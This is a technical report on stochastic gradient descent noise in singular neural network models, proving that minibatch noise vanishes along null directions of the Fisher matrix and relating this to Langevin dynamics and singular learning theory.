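# SGD noise along the null directions of a degenerate Fisher matrix

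## Minibatch noise, the Fisher matrix and singular models

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks. Each step estimates the slope of the loss, the network's average error on its training data, and moves the parameters a short way downhill. Computing the exact slope would take a pass over all the data, so SGD estimates it from a small random sample called a minibatch, which makes each step partly random. Large networks also have more parameters than their data can determine. *Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) describes the parameter settings that fit equally well as continuous families, whereas a small classical model would have one isolated best point. Such a family is called a valley, a connected set of parameter settings that all reach the same minimal loss.

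A network's parameters can move along the floor of a valley without changing the loss. Whether SGD's randomness moves them this way matters because one explanation of why trained networks predict well on new data is Bayesian: a solution gets more weight if a larger volume of equally good parameters surrounds it. That explanation would carry over to SGD most easily if minibatch noise moved the parameters throughout that volume. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls it a central open question whether the Bayesian geometry predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects. The obstacle is that minibatch noise is stronger in some directions than others, and its covariance resembles the Fisher information matrix, which vanishes in directions along the valley floor.

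### The noise in one step

Write w for the list of all parameters, ℓᵢ(w) for the loss on training example i, and L(w) for the average of ℓᵢ(w) over all n examples. The gradient ∇L is the vector of slopes of L, one for each parameter. With learning rate η (the step size) and B examples in the minibatch, one SGD step is

w_new = w − η × (average of ∇ℓᵢ(w) over the minibatch) = w − η∇L(w) + ηξ.

Here ξ is the minibatch noise, the gap between the full gradient and the minibatch's estimate of it. Its mean is zero, because every example has the same chance of selection. Its size in each direction depends on how much the examples disagree with one another, which the noise covariance measures:

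C(w) = average over i of (∇ℓᵢ − ∇L)(∇ℓᵢ − ∇L)ᵀ.

For a unit vector v, vᵀCv is the variance of the single-example gradients along v. Averaging B independent examples divides the variance by B, so the noise in one step has covariance C(w)/B. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2020) show in *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD* that this is exact if the same example can enter a minibatch twice. If it cannot, the covariance is multiplied by (n − B)/(n − 1), which is 0.997 for n = 50,000 examples and B = 128, and the shape of the noise stays the same. Wu and colleagues also write the noise ξ as the matrix of single-example gradients multiplied by a random vector that records the draw. Each noise vector is therefore a weighted sum of single-example gradients, so it has no component along v if none of those gradients does.

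### A valley in the smallest network

The smallest network with a valley takes one number x and returns f = uwx. It has two weights, u and w, and the pair (u, w) plays the part that w alone plays in the general formulas. Suppose that the training labels are y = cx plus random errors of variance σ², and that the loss on one example is ½(uwx − y)². With m for the average of x² and plenty of data, the average loss is

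L(u, w) = ½m(uw − c)² + ½σ².

The model's output depends on u and w only through their product, so the loss is at its minimum, ½σ², at every point of the curve uw = c. For c = 1, the settings (u, w) = (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1) all give the same function, and a continuous path of equally good settings connects them. At any point of the curve, the direction (u, −w) runs along the valley, and the loss increases in the perpendicular, or transverse, direction (w, u).

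### Three matrices that are easy to confuse

To define the Fisher matrix, we treat the network as assigning each input x a probability distribution p(y | x, w) over labels. The loss is −log p at the actual label. This equals squared loss, up to a constant, when the distribution is normal with variance one and centred on the network's output. The Fisher matrix F(w) is the expected value of ∇log p (∇log p)ᵀ, with inputs drawn from the training set and labels drawn from p(y | x, w). It measures how fast the predictions change as the parameters move. A null direction is a vector v with Fv = 0, and a small move along it leaves the predictions unchanged to first order.

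The empirical Fisher uses the actual training labels in place of the model's. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, warns that it differs from F in subtle but very important ways. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, point out that, despite its name, it is not a sampling estimate of F, since the training labels do not come from the model. The Hessian H(w), by contrast, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss L, and its eigenvalues h are the curvatures of the loss along the Hessian's principal directions.

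Squared loss makes the differences visible. Let fᵢ be the network's output on example i and rᵢ = fᵢ − yᵢ its error.

| Matrix | Ingredients | Form for squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher F | gradients with labels from the model | average of ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ |
| Empirical Fisher | gradients with the training labels | average of rᵢ²∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ |
| Hessian H | second derivatives of the loss | average of ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ + rᵢ∇²fᵢ |
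| Noise covariance C | spread of single-example gradients | empirical Fisher − ∇L∇Lᵀ |

The last row holds for any loss. At a minimum ∇L is zero, so C equals the empirical Fisher there. Calling the noise "Fisher-shaped" therefore also assumes that the empirical Fisher is close to F. According to Kunstner and colleagues, F, the empirical Fisher and H all agree near a minimum if the model can represent the true distribution of labels and the data are plentiful relative to the model's capacity. They doubt that these conditions often hold in practice, and good accuracy doesn't show that they do. In their logistic-regression examples, the misspecified models classified at least 85% of cases correctly, against 73% for the correctly specified model, yet the empirical Fisher could still be far from F at the minimum.

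Real networks can nevertheless come close. In *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020) compared the noise covariance with H/B in a three-layer network trained on images of handwritten digits and found a correlation of up to 0.999. Their plot covers only Hessian entries between 0.0001 and 0.5, so it omits the entries nearest to zero, which matter most for valleys.

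In the two-weight network, ∇f = x(w, u), so the Fisher matrix has one nonzero eigenvalue, m(u² + w²), along the transverse direction (w, u), and a zero eigenvalue along (u, −w). The nonzero eigenvalue is 2m at (1, 1) and 4.25m at (2, 0.5), so the loss rises more steeply across the valley at the second point, although it is equally low at both. On the valley floor, H = F and C = σ²F.

The last equation shows why label noise matters. If σ² is zero, the network fits every example exactly, so every single-example gradient vanishes, C is zero in all directions, and SGD stops once it reaches the valley. Kunstner and colleagues make the more general point that when a model fits every example, the empirical Fisher goes to zero while the Hessian generally does not. The argument about valleys therefore assumes that some loss is irreducible, so that noise persists in the transverse directions at the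 minimum. This assumption limits where the argument applies, since very large networks can fit their training data almost perfectly.

### Why neural networks are singular models

Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, call a statistical model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and its Fisher matrix is positive definite, so it has no null directions. They call any other model strictly singular. (Their Fisher matrix uses the true labels where F uses the model's, but the two agree at parameters that reproduce the truth.) *The Loss Kernel* (2025) defines the term locally, calling a model singular at a particular w if the Fisher matrix there is not positive definite. According to the same paper, networks of virtually any architecture are singular.

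One reason is a scaling symmetry in networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input and replace a negative one with zero. Doubling a hidden unit's bias and incoming weights while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Any positive factor works as well as two, so each hidden unit contributes a continuous freedom of the same kind as the slide along uw = c. A single hidden layer of 1,000 active units therefore has at least 1,000 null directions. Murfet and colleagues prove that in feedforward ReLU networks the Fisher matrix is degenerate at all nontrivial weights, and that the Hessian of the expected loss is degenerate at every parameter that reproduces the truth. Networks also have discrete symmetries, since swapping two hidden units doesn't change the output, but a swap jumps from one setting to another and by itself creates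 no valley.

A null direction is not always a valley either. Take a model with one parameter w and output w²x, where the correct output is always zero. At w = 0 the derivative of the output is zero, so the Fisher matrix is zero, but the loss rises as the fourth power of the distance from w = 0. In Shirodkar's general treatment, if the gap between the model and the truth grows as t²ᵏ with the distance t from the exact fit, the Fisher matrix along that direction grows as t²ᵏ⁻². The example has k = 2. Along a true valley, the gap stays at zero.

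Valleys can also cross. When c = 0, the two-weight network has its minimum wherever u or w is zero, so the minima form the two coordinate axes. At the origin, where the axes cross, F is zero in every direction. Levine uses a loss of the same shape, a²b², as the simplest example of a singularity. Other directions, known as sloppy, have a small but nonzero Fisher value. Noise does act along sloppy directions, but they are hard to distinguish from null ones by measurement in a trained network, because so many eigenvalues are near zero.

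### Drift, diffusion and Langevin dynamics

Thousands of small random steps are easier to analyse as continuous motion. Let time be t = η × (number of steps), so that one step advances the clock by η. During that step the parameters move by −η∇L on average, and the noise adds a displacement of covariance η²C/B, which is η times (η/B)C. A Wiener process W, the mathematical model of Brownian motion, spreads in just this way, with a variance that grows in proportion to the time elapsed. The matching stochastic differential equation is

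dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(η/B) C(w)^(1/2) dW,

where C^(1/2) is the matrix square root of C. The −∇L term is the drift, the average motion of the parameters. The dW term is the diffusion, the random spreading around that motion, and the noise scale η/B sets its strength. Suppose that η is 0.1, B is 100, and the single-example gradients have variance one along some direction in which the loss is flat. The diffusion adds 0.001 to the variance per unit of time. After 10,000 steps, or t = 1,000, the parameter has typically strayed by a distance of about one. Small noise can thus carry a network a long way along a valley, provided that it has a component there at all.

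Li, Tai and E (2018), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, show that over a fixed stretch of time, averages computed from this equation approach those of SGD as η shrinks. The two then have nearly the same distribution, though individual paths need not match. The result does not require the steps of SGD to be Gaussian, although the Wiener process is. This matters because the evidence on Gaussian noise is mixed. Xie and colleagues found the noise close to Gaussian in their network for minibatches larger than 16, while Wu and colleagues cite tests in which it looked Gaussian only early in training, with minibatches above 256, and conclude that in general it is not. Because the result covers a fixed stretch of time, it does not by itself justify letting t run to infinity, as a "stationary distribution" requires. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep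 Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, add that the equation leaves out momentum (a common addition to SGD that reuses past gradients) and misses effects of finite step size.

Langevin dynamics is the same downhill motion with noise of equal strength in every direction:

dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(2T) dW.

The constant T is called the temperature, a name that comes from the physics of a particle in a warm fluid. Over time, Langevin dynamics approaches an equilibrium in which the probability density at w is proportional to exp(−L(w)/T). (An endless valley such as uw = c needs a boundary, or a penalty on large weights, to keep the total probability finite.) Two points with the same loss have the same density, so in equilibrium the dynamics visits every part of a valley floor.

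If C(w) were the identity matrix everywhere, the SGD equation would be Langevin dynamics at temperature T = η/(2B), or 0.0005 with the numbers above. Huang and Deng, like many others, refer to such an effective temperature, but they stress that real minibatch noise varies with direction and position, so SGD need not settle into the density exp(−L/T). In the two-weight network, only the transverse direction has anything like a temperature.

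### SGD as a Bayesian sampler

Bayesian statistics replaces the single best parameter with a posterior, a probability distribution over parameters given the data. The posterior is proportional to exp(−nL(w)) times a prior, which encodes what was plausible before seeing the data. With a flat prior, this is the Langevin equilibrium at temperature 1/n, so Langevin noise is a standard tool for sampling from a posterior. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei proposed using plain SGD instead, without added noise, first in *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2016) and then in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017). SGD with a constant learning rate descends and then fluctuates around the minimum, and they proposed tuning these fluctuations until their distribution resembles the posterior.

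Their derivation makes four assumptions. The noise is Gaussian, its covariance C is constant in the region that SGD visits, the continuous-time equation holds, and the loss in that region is a quadratic bowl with a positive definite Hessian. The distribution of the jitter is then Gaussian too, and its covariance Σ solves

HΣ + ΣH = (η/B)C.

Under these assumptions, the learning rate that brings SGD closest to the posterior is 2BD/n divided by the sum of the diagonal entries of C, where D is the number of parameters. Even at this rate, SGD's distribution can still differ considerably from the posterior. For example, if two parameters have curvatures 1 and 100, C equals H, and n is 1,000, the posterior variances are 0.001 and 0.00001. SGD has a variance of about 0.00002 in both directions, which is about fifty times too small where the curvature is 1 and twice too large where it is 100. Mandt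 and colleagues show that SGD samples the exact posterior if a matrix proportional to the inverse of C replaces the single learning rate.

A matrix with null directions has no inverse. Mandt and colleagues assume that C has full rank. They note that otherwise Σ will not have full rank either, and suggest adding a little noise of equal strength in all directions to fix this, which would turn SGD partly into Langevin dynamics. The full-rank assumption does little harm for the regular models they had in mind, such as linear and logistic regression, but in a singular model it excludes the null directions.

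The other assumptions also fail in a valley. Wu and colleagues call constant covariance unrealistic, and the two-weight network supports this, since C points along (1, 1) at one place on the curve and along (0.5, 2) at another. The valley floor is also not a quadratic bowl, because its curvature along the valley is zero. With Langevin noise on a straight, endless floor, the parameters wander ever further and no stationary spread exists. With minibatch noise, both H and C are zero along the valley, so the equation for Σ reduces to 0 = 0 and does not constrain the spread in that direction.

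## Why minibatch noise vanishes along null directions

In the two-weight network, minibatch noise has no component along the valley because every example's gradient points across it. More generally, minibatch noise has no component along the null directions of any model trained by plain SGD. The proof is short and uses no approximation, so the result holds for every learning rate, batch size and noise distribution. Some flat directions of a loss are not null directions, and identifying the ones that are is harder than proving this result.

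### No example has a slope along a null direction

Write gᵢ for the gradient ∇ℓᵢ(w) of example i, and let v be a unit vector that the empirical Fisher maps to zero. Then

0 = vᵀ(average of gᵢgᵢᵀ)v = average of (v·gᵢ)².

An average of squares is zero only if every square is zero, so v·gᵢ = 0 for every training example. A minibatch gradient is an average of some of the gᵢ, so it is orthogonal to v whichever examples the minibatch contains. The SGD step is −η times this gradient, so it leaves the component of w along v unchanged, with neither drift nor noise in that direction.

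Minibatch noise is also small along a nearly null direction. If the average of (v·gᵢ)² is a small number ε, the mean square of the minibatch gradient's component along v is (v·∇L)² + vᵀCv/B, which is at most ε. For ε = 10⁻⁸, a typical component is no larger than 0.0001. If v and ε stayed the same for a million steps at η = 0.1, noise of this size would spread the parameters by about 0.01 along v.

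Having zero noise covariance C along a direction v is a weaker condition than having zero empirical Fisher along v. If vᵀCv = 0, all examples have the same slope along v, but that slope can still be nonzero and move the parameters. For example, a penalty on large weights adds the same gradient to every example, so it produces drift without noise. Kunstner and colleagues suggest describing the empirical Fisher as the gradient's non-central second moment. That description fits the proof, because if the second moment along v is zero, both the average slope and the spread around it are zero.

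The proof does not apply to optimisers that rescale each coordinate of the gradient. Adam, for example, divides each coordinate by a running estimate of its typical size. According to Kunstner and colleagues, this effectively cancels the gradient's magnitude, so the method comes close to using only the signs of the coordinates. At (2, 0.5) in the two-weight network, every gradient is a multiple of (0.5, 2), which is orthogonal to the valley direction (2, −0.5). The signs alone give a multiple of (1, 1), which has a component along the valley. Adam can therefore move along a valley even though no example's loss slopes in that direction.

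### From the empirical Fisher to the Fisher matrix

F averages over the model's labels rather than the training labels. Its value along v is

vᵀFv = average over i of Σ_y p(y | xᵢ, w) (v·∇log p(y | xᵢ, w))².

The quadratic form vᵀFv is again an average of squares. If it is zero, log p has no slope along v for any label to which the model gives positive probability, so a small move along v leaves the predictions unchanged to first order. The actual label has positive probability, since otherwise the loss would be infinite, so its gradient along v is also zero. Every null direction of F is therefore a null direction of the empirical Fisher too, and the orthogonality proof applies.

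Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, name squared loss and softmax cross-entropy as the most common losses for regression and classification. For both, the argument can be made concrete with the Jacobian Jᵢ, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs on example i with respect to the parameters. The vector Jᵢv gives the rates at which the outputs change as the parameters move along v.

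For squared loss, the gradient on example i is Jᵢᵀ(fᵢ − yᵢ), so its component along v is (fᵢ − yᵢ)·Jᵢv. Labels sampled from the model scatter around fᵢ in every direction, so this component is zero for all of them only if Jᵢv = 0. It is then also zero for the training label, however large the error.

A softmax classifier computes a score for each class, then exponentiates the scores and divides by the sum of the exponentials to get probabilities pₖ. The loss is −log of the correct class's probability. If the scores change along v at rates u = Jᵢv, the loss has slope Σₖ pₖuₖ − u_y along v when the label is y. When labels are drawn from the model's own probabilities, the mean square of this slope is the variance of uₖ, where class k has probability pₖ. For example, suppose three classes have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and v raises only the first score, so that u = (1, 0, 0). The slope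 is −0.3 if the label is the first class and 0.7 otherwise, and its mean square is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

This variance is zero only if every score changes at the same rate. Such a change multiplies all the exponentials in the softmax by the same factor, which cancels when each is divided by their sum. A softmax classifier can therefore have null directions that change its scores but not its probabilities, such as the direction that raises all the output biases by the same amount.

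The implication does not run the other way. At a perfect fit, noise vanishes even in directions along which the predictions change.

### The valleys of a realizable model

A model is realizable if some parameter setting reproduces the true distribution of labels. With unlimited data, the average loss exceeds its lowest possible value by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's. This divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, so the optimal parameters of a realizable model are exactly those that reproduce the true distribution. They all make the same predictions on the inputs that occur.

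Suppose that a smooth curve w(s) runs through this optimal set. Along the curve, log p(y | x, w(s)) does not change with s, so its derivative is zero:

w′(s)·∇log p(y | x, w(s)) = 0 for every x and y.

The tangent w′(s) is thus orthogonal to the loss gradient of every possible example, even one with a wrong label. This holds exactly for a finite training set as well as for unlimited data. In the two-weight network, the gradient of one example is (uwx − y)x times (w, u), so its dot product with the tangent (u, −w) is (uwx − y)x(wu − uw) = 0.

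The derivative argument requires only that predictions stay the same along the curve, so it holds even where the model fits badly. Realizability ensures that predictions are constant along every valley. However, the result applies to only one step at a time, because the null direction can change as the parameters move.

### A flat average loss can still be noisy

Without realizability, SGD can move at random even where the average loss is flat. For example, a model with one parameter w and two training examples might have losses +aw and −aw. The average loss is zero everywhere, so its gradient and Hessian are also zero. The single-example gradients are +a and −a, so the noise variance is a². With a = 1, η = 0.1 and one example per minibatch, each step changes w by +0.1 or −0.1 at random. After 10,000 steps, w is typically about 10 away from where it started.

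The same thing can happen with ordinary squared loss, which, unlike these losses, is bounded below and comes from a model that assigns probabilities to labels. Suppose a model with one parameter w outputs cos w on one training example and sin w on another, and both labels are zero. The average loss is ¼(cos²w + sin²w), which equals ¼ everywhere, so every w is a minimum.

The two single-example gradients are −½ sin 2w and +½ sin 2w. At w = π/4 they are −½ and +½, so the noise variance along the valley is ¼. As w moves, the model's predictions change, and the loss on one example falls by exactly as much as the loss on the other rises. No value of w makes both outputs zero, so the model is not realizable.

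### When the Hessian equals the Fisher matrix

The gradient ∇L is zero at every point on a valley floor w(s), so differentiating it along the curve gives H(w)w′(s) = 0. The direction along the floor is therefore a null direction of the Hessian H. Minibatch noise, however, vanishes along the null directions of the Fisher matrix F, so inferring an absence of noise from flatness requires a reason to think H and F have the same null directions.

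The classical reason is the information matrix equality. Differentiating log p twice gives

∇²log p = ∇²p/p − ∇log p ∇log pᵀ.

Now average over labels drawn from the model. The first term becomes Σ_y ∇²p(y | x, w), which is the second derivative of the total probability. Since the total is one at every w, this term is zero. What remains is

F(w) = expected value of −∇²log p, with labels from the model.

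The right-hand side is the Hessian the loss would have if the model had generated the labels. At the true parameter of a well-specified model, the labels do follow the model's distribution, so H = F with plentiful data.

The two-example loss shows how the equality works. If +aw and −aw were the negative log-probabilities of two labels, the probabilities would be exp(−aw) and exp(aw), which add up to more than one. Dividing both by their sum makes them valid probabilities and adds log(exp(aw) + exp(−aw)) to each loss. At w = 0, where the model gives the two labels equal probability, the added term has curvature a², equal to the noise variance, so the noisy direction is no longer flat.

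At other parameters, the actual labels no longer follow the model's distribution, and the term ∇²p/p need not average to zero. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (Zhang, Yang and Tu, 2026) expresses the Hessian as the empirical Fisher minus a matrix R, the average of ∇²p/p over the actual labels. R is zero under realizability, but the paper argues that this condition fails for trained classifiers because each training input has one fixed label. To match that, the model would have to give the label a probability of exactly one, which a softmax classifier can do only with infinite weights.

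Their argument is strong against setting C proportional to H on a training set. It does not affect the orthogonality proof, which uses neither realizability nor the Hessian. It also applies less well to data with real randomness in the labels, because the two-weight network reproduces such data with finite weights and the average over many examples replaces the single fixed label.

Zhang and colleagues also object to the units. Doubling the loss doubles H but multiplies C by four, so the two can be equal for at most one scale of the loss. In the two-weight network, C = σ²H on the valley floor, and dividing the loss by σ² makes them equal. This is the scale at which the loss is the true negative log-likelihood. A change of scale cannot create or remove a null direction, though it does matter for the strength of the noise elsewhere. (In the network layers that they measured, the diagonal entries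 of C grew as a power of those of H, with an exponent between one and two.)

A second way of splitting the Hessian shows where curvature along a null direction can come from. When a loss depends on the parameters through the network's outputs, the chain rule splits H into a Gauss–Newton term and a residual term. For squared loss, these are the averages of ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ and rᵢ∇²fᵢ given earlier. For softmax, the Gauss–Newton term is the average of Jᵢᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Jᵢ.

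Kunstner and colleagues explain that the Gauss–Newton term equals F for both losses, because the second derivative of log p with respect to the outputs does not depend on the label. H and F therefore differ only by the residual term. They bound its size by the size of the errors, and it is zero at a perfect fit. Along a null direction of F, the Gauss–Newton term contributes nothing, so any curvature of the loss there comes from errors combined with the curvature of the outputs with respect to the parameters.

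The cosine and sine model is the opposite case. Its Gauss–Newton term is ½ and its residual term is −½ at every w, so its Hessian is zero even though its Fisher matrix is ½.

### Null directions that leave the valley

At the origin of the two-weight network, F is zero in every direction, and so is the noise. But when c = 0, the loss rises along the diagonal u = w = s, where it exceeds the minimum by ½ms⁴. H is also zero at the origin, so the second derivatives there don't reflect this rise.

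With c = 1, the Hessian at the origin is no longer zero. It has curvature +m along (1, −1) and −m along (1, 1), so the origin is a saddle point and the loss decreases along (1, 1). SGD that starts exactly at the origin never leaves, because every minibatch gradient is zero there. The absence of noise at the origin therefore does not guarantee that nearby points along v are equally good.

*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, a post about low-dimensional examples, derives a proportionality between C and the Hessian H near a critical point, where ∇L = 0, for models that are linear in the input data. This implies zero noise along flat directions. The two-weight network is one of these models, and the proportionality holds on its valley floor. It fails at the saddle point with c = 1, where C is zero but H is not. The proportionality therefore requires the model to fit the true relationship at the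 critical point, so that the residual term is zero.

Even at such a point, the noise follows F more closely than H. An example is the model with output w²x from the previous section, with normally distributed label noise of variance σ² around a correct output of zero. Near w = 0, the Fisher value is 4mw², the curvature is 6mw², and the noise variance is about 4σ²mw², so all three go to zero as w does. The noise variance is about σ² times the Fisher value, as in the two-weight network, but only about (2/3)σ² times the curvature.

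| Model and direction | Fisher value | Curvature of the loss | Noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weights, along the valley | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two weights, across the valley at (1, 1), no label noise | 2m | 2m | 0 |
| Two weights, c = 1, at the origin along (1, 1) | 0 | −m | 0 |
| Outputs cos w and sin w, at w = π/4 | ½ | 0 | ¼ |
| Output w²x, near w = 0 | 4mw² | 6mw² | about 4σ²mw² |

### Noise above the valley floor

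Away from a minimum, parameters with equal loss usually give many different prediction rules. Suppose a linear model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and two training examples with losses ½w₁² and ½w₂². The average loss is constant on circles around the origin. At distance r from the origin on the line w₁ = w₂, the two examples have slopes of +r/2 and −r/2 along the circle. The noise variance along the circle is therefore r²/4, although the average loss has no slope in that direction.

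A direction that is null on the floor of a valley can receive noise just above it. Suppose a model outputs wx₁ + uwx₂, the correct output is zero, the labels have noise variance σ², and the inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean zero and mean square m. Any point with w = 0 is optimal, so the valley floor is the line on which w = 0 and u varies freely. On this line, u has no effect on the output and receives no noise. At w = 0.1, changing u does change the output, and the noise variance along u is about 0.01σ²m. In the two-weight network, by contrast, the output depends only on uw, so the direction (u, −w) is null at every height above the floor.

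With label noise, SGD is always slightly off the valley floor because the transverse noise keeps pushing it away. In a valley like the second one, the noise along the null directions is therefore exactly zero on the floor but zero only to leading order in the region SGD visits.

### How C, F and H came to stand for one another

Much of the literature treats C, F and H as interchangeable near a minimum. *A Walk with SGD* (2018) relates the noise covariance to the Hessian through the Gauss–Newton decomposition, to explain why noise with SGD's covariance works better than noise of equal strength in every direction. *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) spells out the whole chain, which has five approximations and one exact equality. Starting from C, the paper drops the term ∇L∇Lᵀ, because noise dominates the average gradient late in training. It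 then replaces the empirical Fisher at the current parameters with its value at the true parameter, and replaces that value with F. F equals H exactly at the true parameter, and two more approximations lead from H back to the Hessian of the training loss at the current parameters.

They studied how SGD leaves sharp minima, so they were less interested in the flat directions. They calculate that, for a short time t after a start at a minimum, noise raises the expected loss by about (t/2)Tr(HΣ), where Σ is the covariance of the noise in the continuous-time equation and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Noise along a flat direction adds nothing to this sum. For the same total variance, noise aligned with the steep directions therefore drives SGD out of a minimum faster than Langevin noise does, and this alignment also keeps the noise out of null directions.

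Zhu and colleagues also prove a relation between the empirical Fisher and H without assuming a true parameter. Their network has one hidden layer, fixed output weights and a piecewise linear activation such as ReLU. The loss is squared error on labels of zero or one, and a threshold keeps the output between δ and 1 − δ for a small positive δ. The empirical Fisher is then at least δ²H almost everywhere. Near minima where no error exceeds δ + ε, it is also at most (δ + ε)²H. Where both bounds hold, the two matrices have the same null directions.

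Because the output weights are fixed, the output is piecewise linear in the trainable weights, so the residual term is zero almost everywhere. The threshold prevents a perfect fit, so the noise in the steep directions cannot vanish. But fixing the output weights also removes the trade-off between a hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights that creates the most familiar valleys in ReLU networks, so the theorem has little bearing on those valleys.

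Wu and colleagues compared gradient descent with added Gaussian noise of covariance C to gradient descent with Gaussian noise whose covariance is the uncentred matrix, which they call the Fisher and this report calls the empirical Fisher. They trained a small convolutional network on 1,000 images of clothing and two larger networks on photographs of house numbers and everyday objects. Test accuracy was nearly the same with both kinds of noise, and both matched SGD.

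Their conclusion that the two kinds of noise are equivalent throughout training is too strong mathematically, because the two covariances differ by exactly ∇L∇Lᵀ/B, which can be large early in training and disappears only as the gradient does. They base the conclusion on the random weights that generate the noise, which differ only by subtraction of a mean that is close to zero. The difference in covariance doesn't matter along null directions, since both kinds of noise are weighted sums of single-example gradients.

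*A Theoretical Analysis of Noise Geometry in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) describes a heuristic that keeps the dependence on the errors, which simply identifying C with H loses. In this heuristic, the noise is proportional to the loss and concentrates in sharp directions. For squared loss, this amounts to replacing the average of rᵢ²∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ with 2LF, which treats the size of an error as unrelated to the gradient of the output. The approximation correctly gives no noise at a perfect fit and none along the null directions of F. In the cosine and sine model at w = π/4, it also gives the correct noise variance of ¼, whereas setting C proportional to H gives zero.

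*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) still uses the stronger assumption that the covariance of the gradient noise is the Fisher matrix F, and derives a stationary distribution for SGD from it. Along a null direction of F, this assumption correctly gives zero noise, but a stationary distribution along that direction then has to come from something other than diffusion.

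## The volume that the free energy counts, and how Langevin dynamics samples it

Plain SGD has no diffusion along a null direction, whereas a Bayesian posterior spreads over the whole valley. How much this difference matters depends on what the posterior gains from a valley. Singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's extension of large-sample Bayesian statistics to singular models, measures this gain as a volume of nearly optimal parameters. The theory depends mainly on how fast that volume shrinks as the definition of "nearly optimal" tightens, and the length of the valley does not affect this rate.

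### How fast the volume of good parameters shrinks

Write K(w) for the amount by which the expected loss on fresh data at w exceeds its minimum. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters in some bounded region with K(w) ≤ ε. If K is analytic, meaning that it has a convergent power series around every point, then as ε goes to zero

V(ε) ~ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, a positive rational number. The integer m ≥ 1 is its multiplicity, and c is a constant. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) applies the same law to a small ball around one minimum w* and calls the exponent there the local learning coefficient of w*. The paper also interprets this coefficient as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify a parameter precisely enough to halve an already small error.

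In a bowl with d curved directions, the good parameters form an ellipsoid whose radii shrink as √ε. Its volume shrinks as ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. Each curved direction adds ½ to λ, and flat directions add nothing. Other shapes give other exponents, as these losses show for a and b between −1 and 1.

| Loss K(a, b) | λ | m | Area with K ≤ 10⁻⁴ | Area with K ≤ 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b², a bowl | 1 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.00000003 |
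| b², a straight valley | ½ | 1 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| a²b², two crossing valleys | ½ | 2 | 0.22 | 0.004 |
| a²b⁴, crossing valleys of unequal flatness | ¼ | 1 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| (a² + b²)⁴, one very flat point | ¼ | 1 | 0.31 | 0.03 |

The last loss has a single best point and no valley. It still has a larger volume of nearly optimal parameters than the straight valley, by a factor that grows as ε shrinks. The volume in this theory therefore depends on both the extent of the valley floor and how slowly the loss rises away from it.

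### From volume to free energy

The Bayesian free energy of a model with prior density φ is

F = −log ∫ φ(w) exp(−nL(w)) dw.

It is minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the data after averaging over the prior. Restricting the integral to one region gives that region's local free energy, and the region's share of the posterior is proportional to exp(−F). The factor exp(−nL) suppresses parameters whose excess loss is much more than 1/n, so the integral is roughly exp(−nL) at the best point multiplied by V(1/n). Taking minus the logarithm of the volume law at ε = 1/n gives Watanabe's expansion,

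F = nL(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded as n grows,

where w₀ is an optimal parameter. Watanabe's proof assumes that K is analytic and that the model can reproduce the true distribution. It also assumes a bound on how much the log-likelihood ratio between the truth and the model varies from example to example. Under the same conditions, as Levine sets out, the posterior's averaged prediction has an expected error of about λ/n on fresh data, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. A small λ therefore goes with good generalisation, at least for a learner that averages over the posterior.

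Lau and colleagues label nL(w₀) as energy and λ log n as entropy, by analogy with physics. A region with higher training loss can still have more posterior weight if its learning coefficient is small enough. At n = 50,000, a learning coefficient smaller by 10 offsets a training loss higher by 10 × log(50,000)/50,000, or about 0.002. A smaller λ is therefore evidence of greater posterior weight only between regions of equal loss.

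### The price of a curved direction and the value of length

Consider a straight valley of length ℓ, with loss L_min + ½hy² for 0 ≤ x ≤ ℓ. The excess loss is at most ε when |y| ≤ √(2ε/h), so

V(ε) = 2ℓ√(2ε/h).

This gives λ = ½ and m = 1, and the length appears only in the constant c. With a constant prior density φ₀ on the strip, the free energy is

F = nL_min + ½ log n + ½ log(h/2π) − log ℓ − log φ₀.

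Making the valley ten times as long lowers F by log 10, or 2.3, regardless of the amount of data. If the direction x were also curved, F would rise by about ½ log n, which is 3.5 for n = 1,000 and 6.9 for n = 1,000,000. Suppose a valley of length one and an isolated bowl have the same minimal loss, and all nonzero curvatures are one. The valley then holds about 13 times as much posterior probability as the bowl when n = 1,000, and about 400 times as much when n = 1,000,000.

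The −log ℓ term arises because the posterior occupies the whole length of the valley, which SGD would do only if it spread along x. The reduction of ½ log n comes from the missing curvature along x, which is a property of the loss around each point of the floor. A network that stops at one point therefore has this property even if it never moves along the floor.

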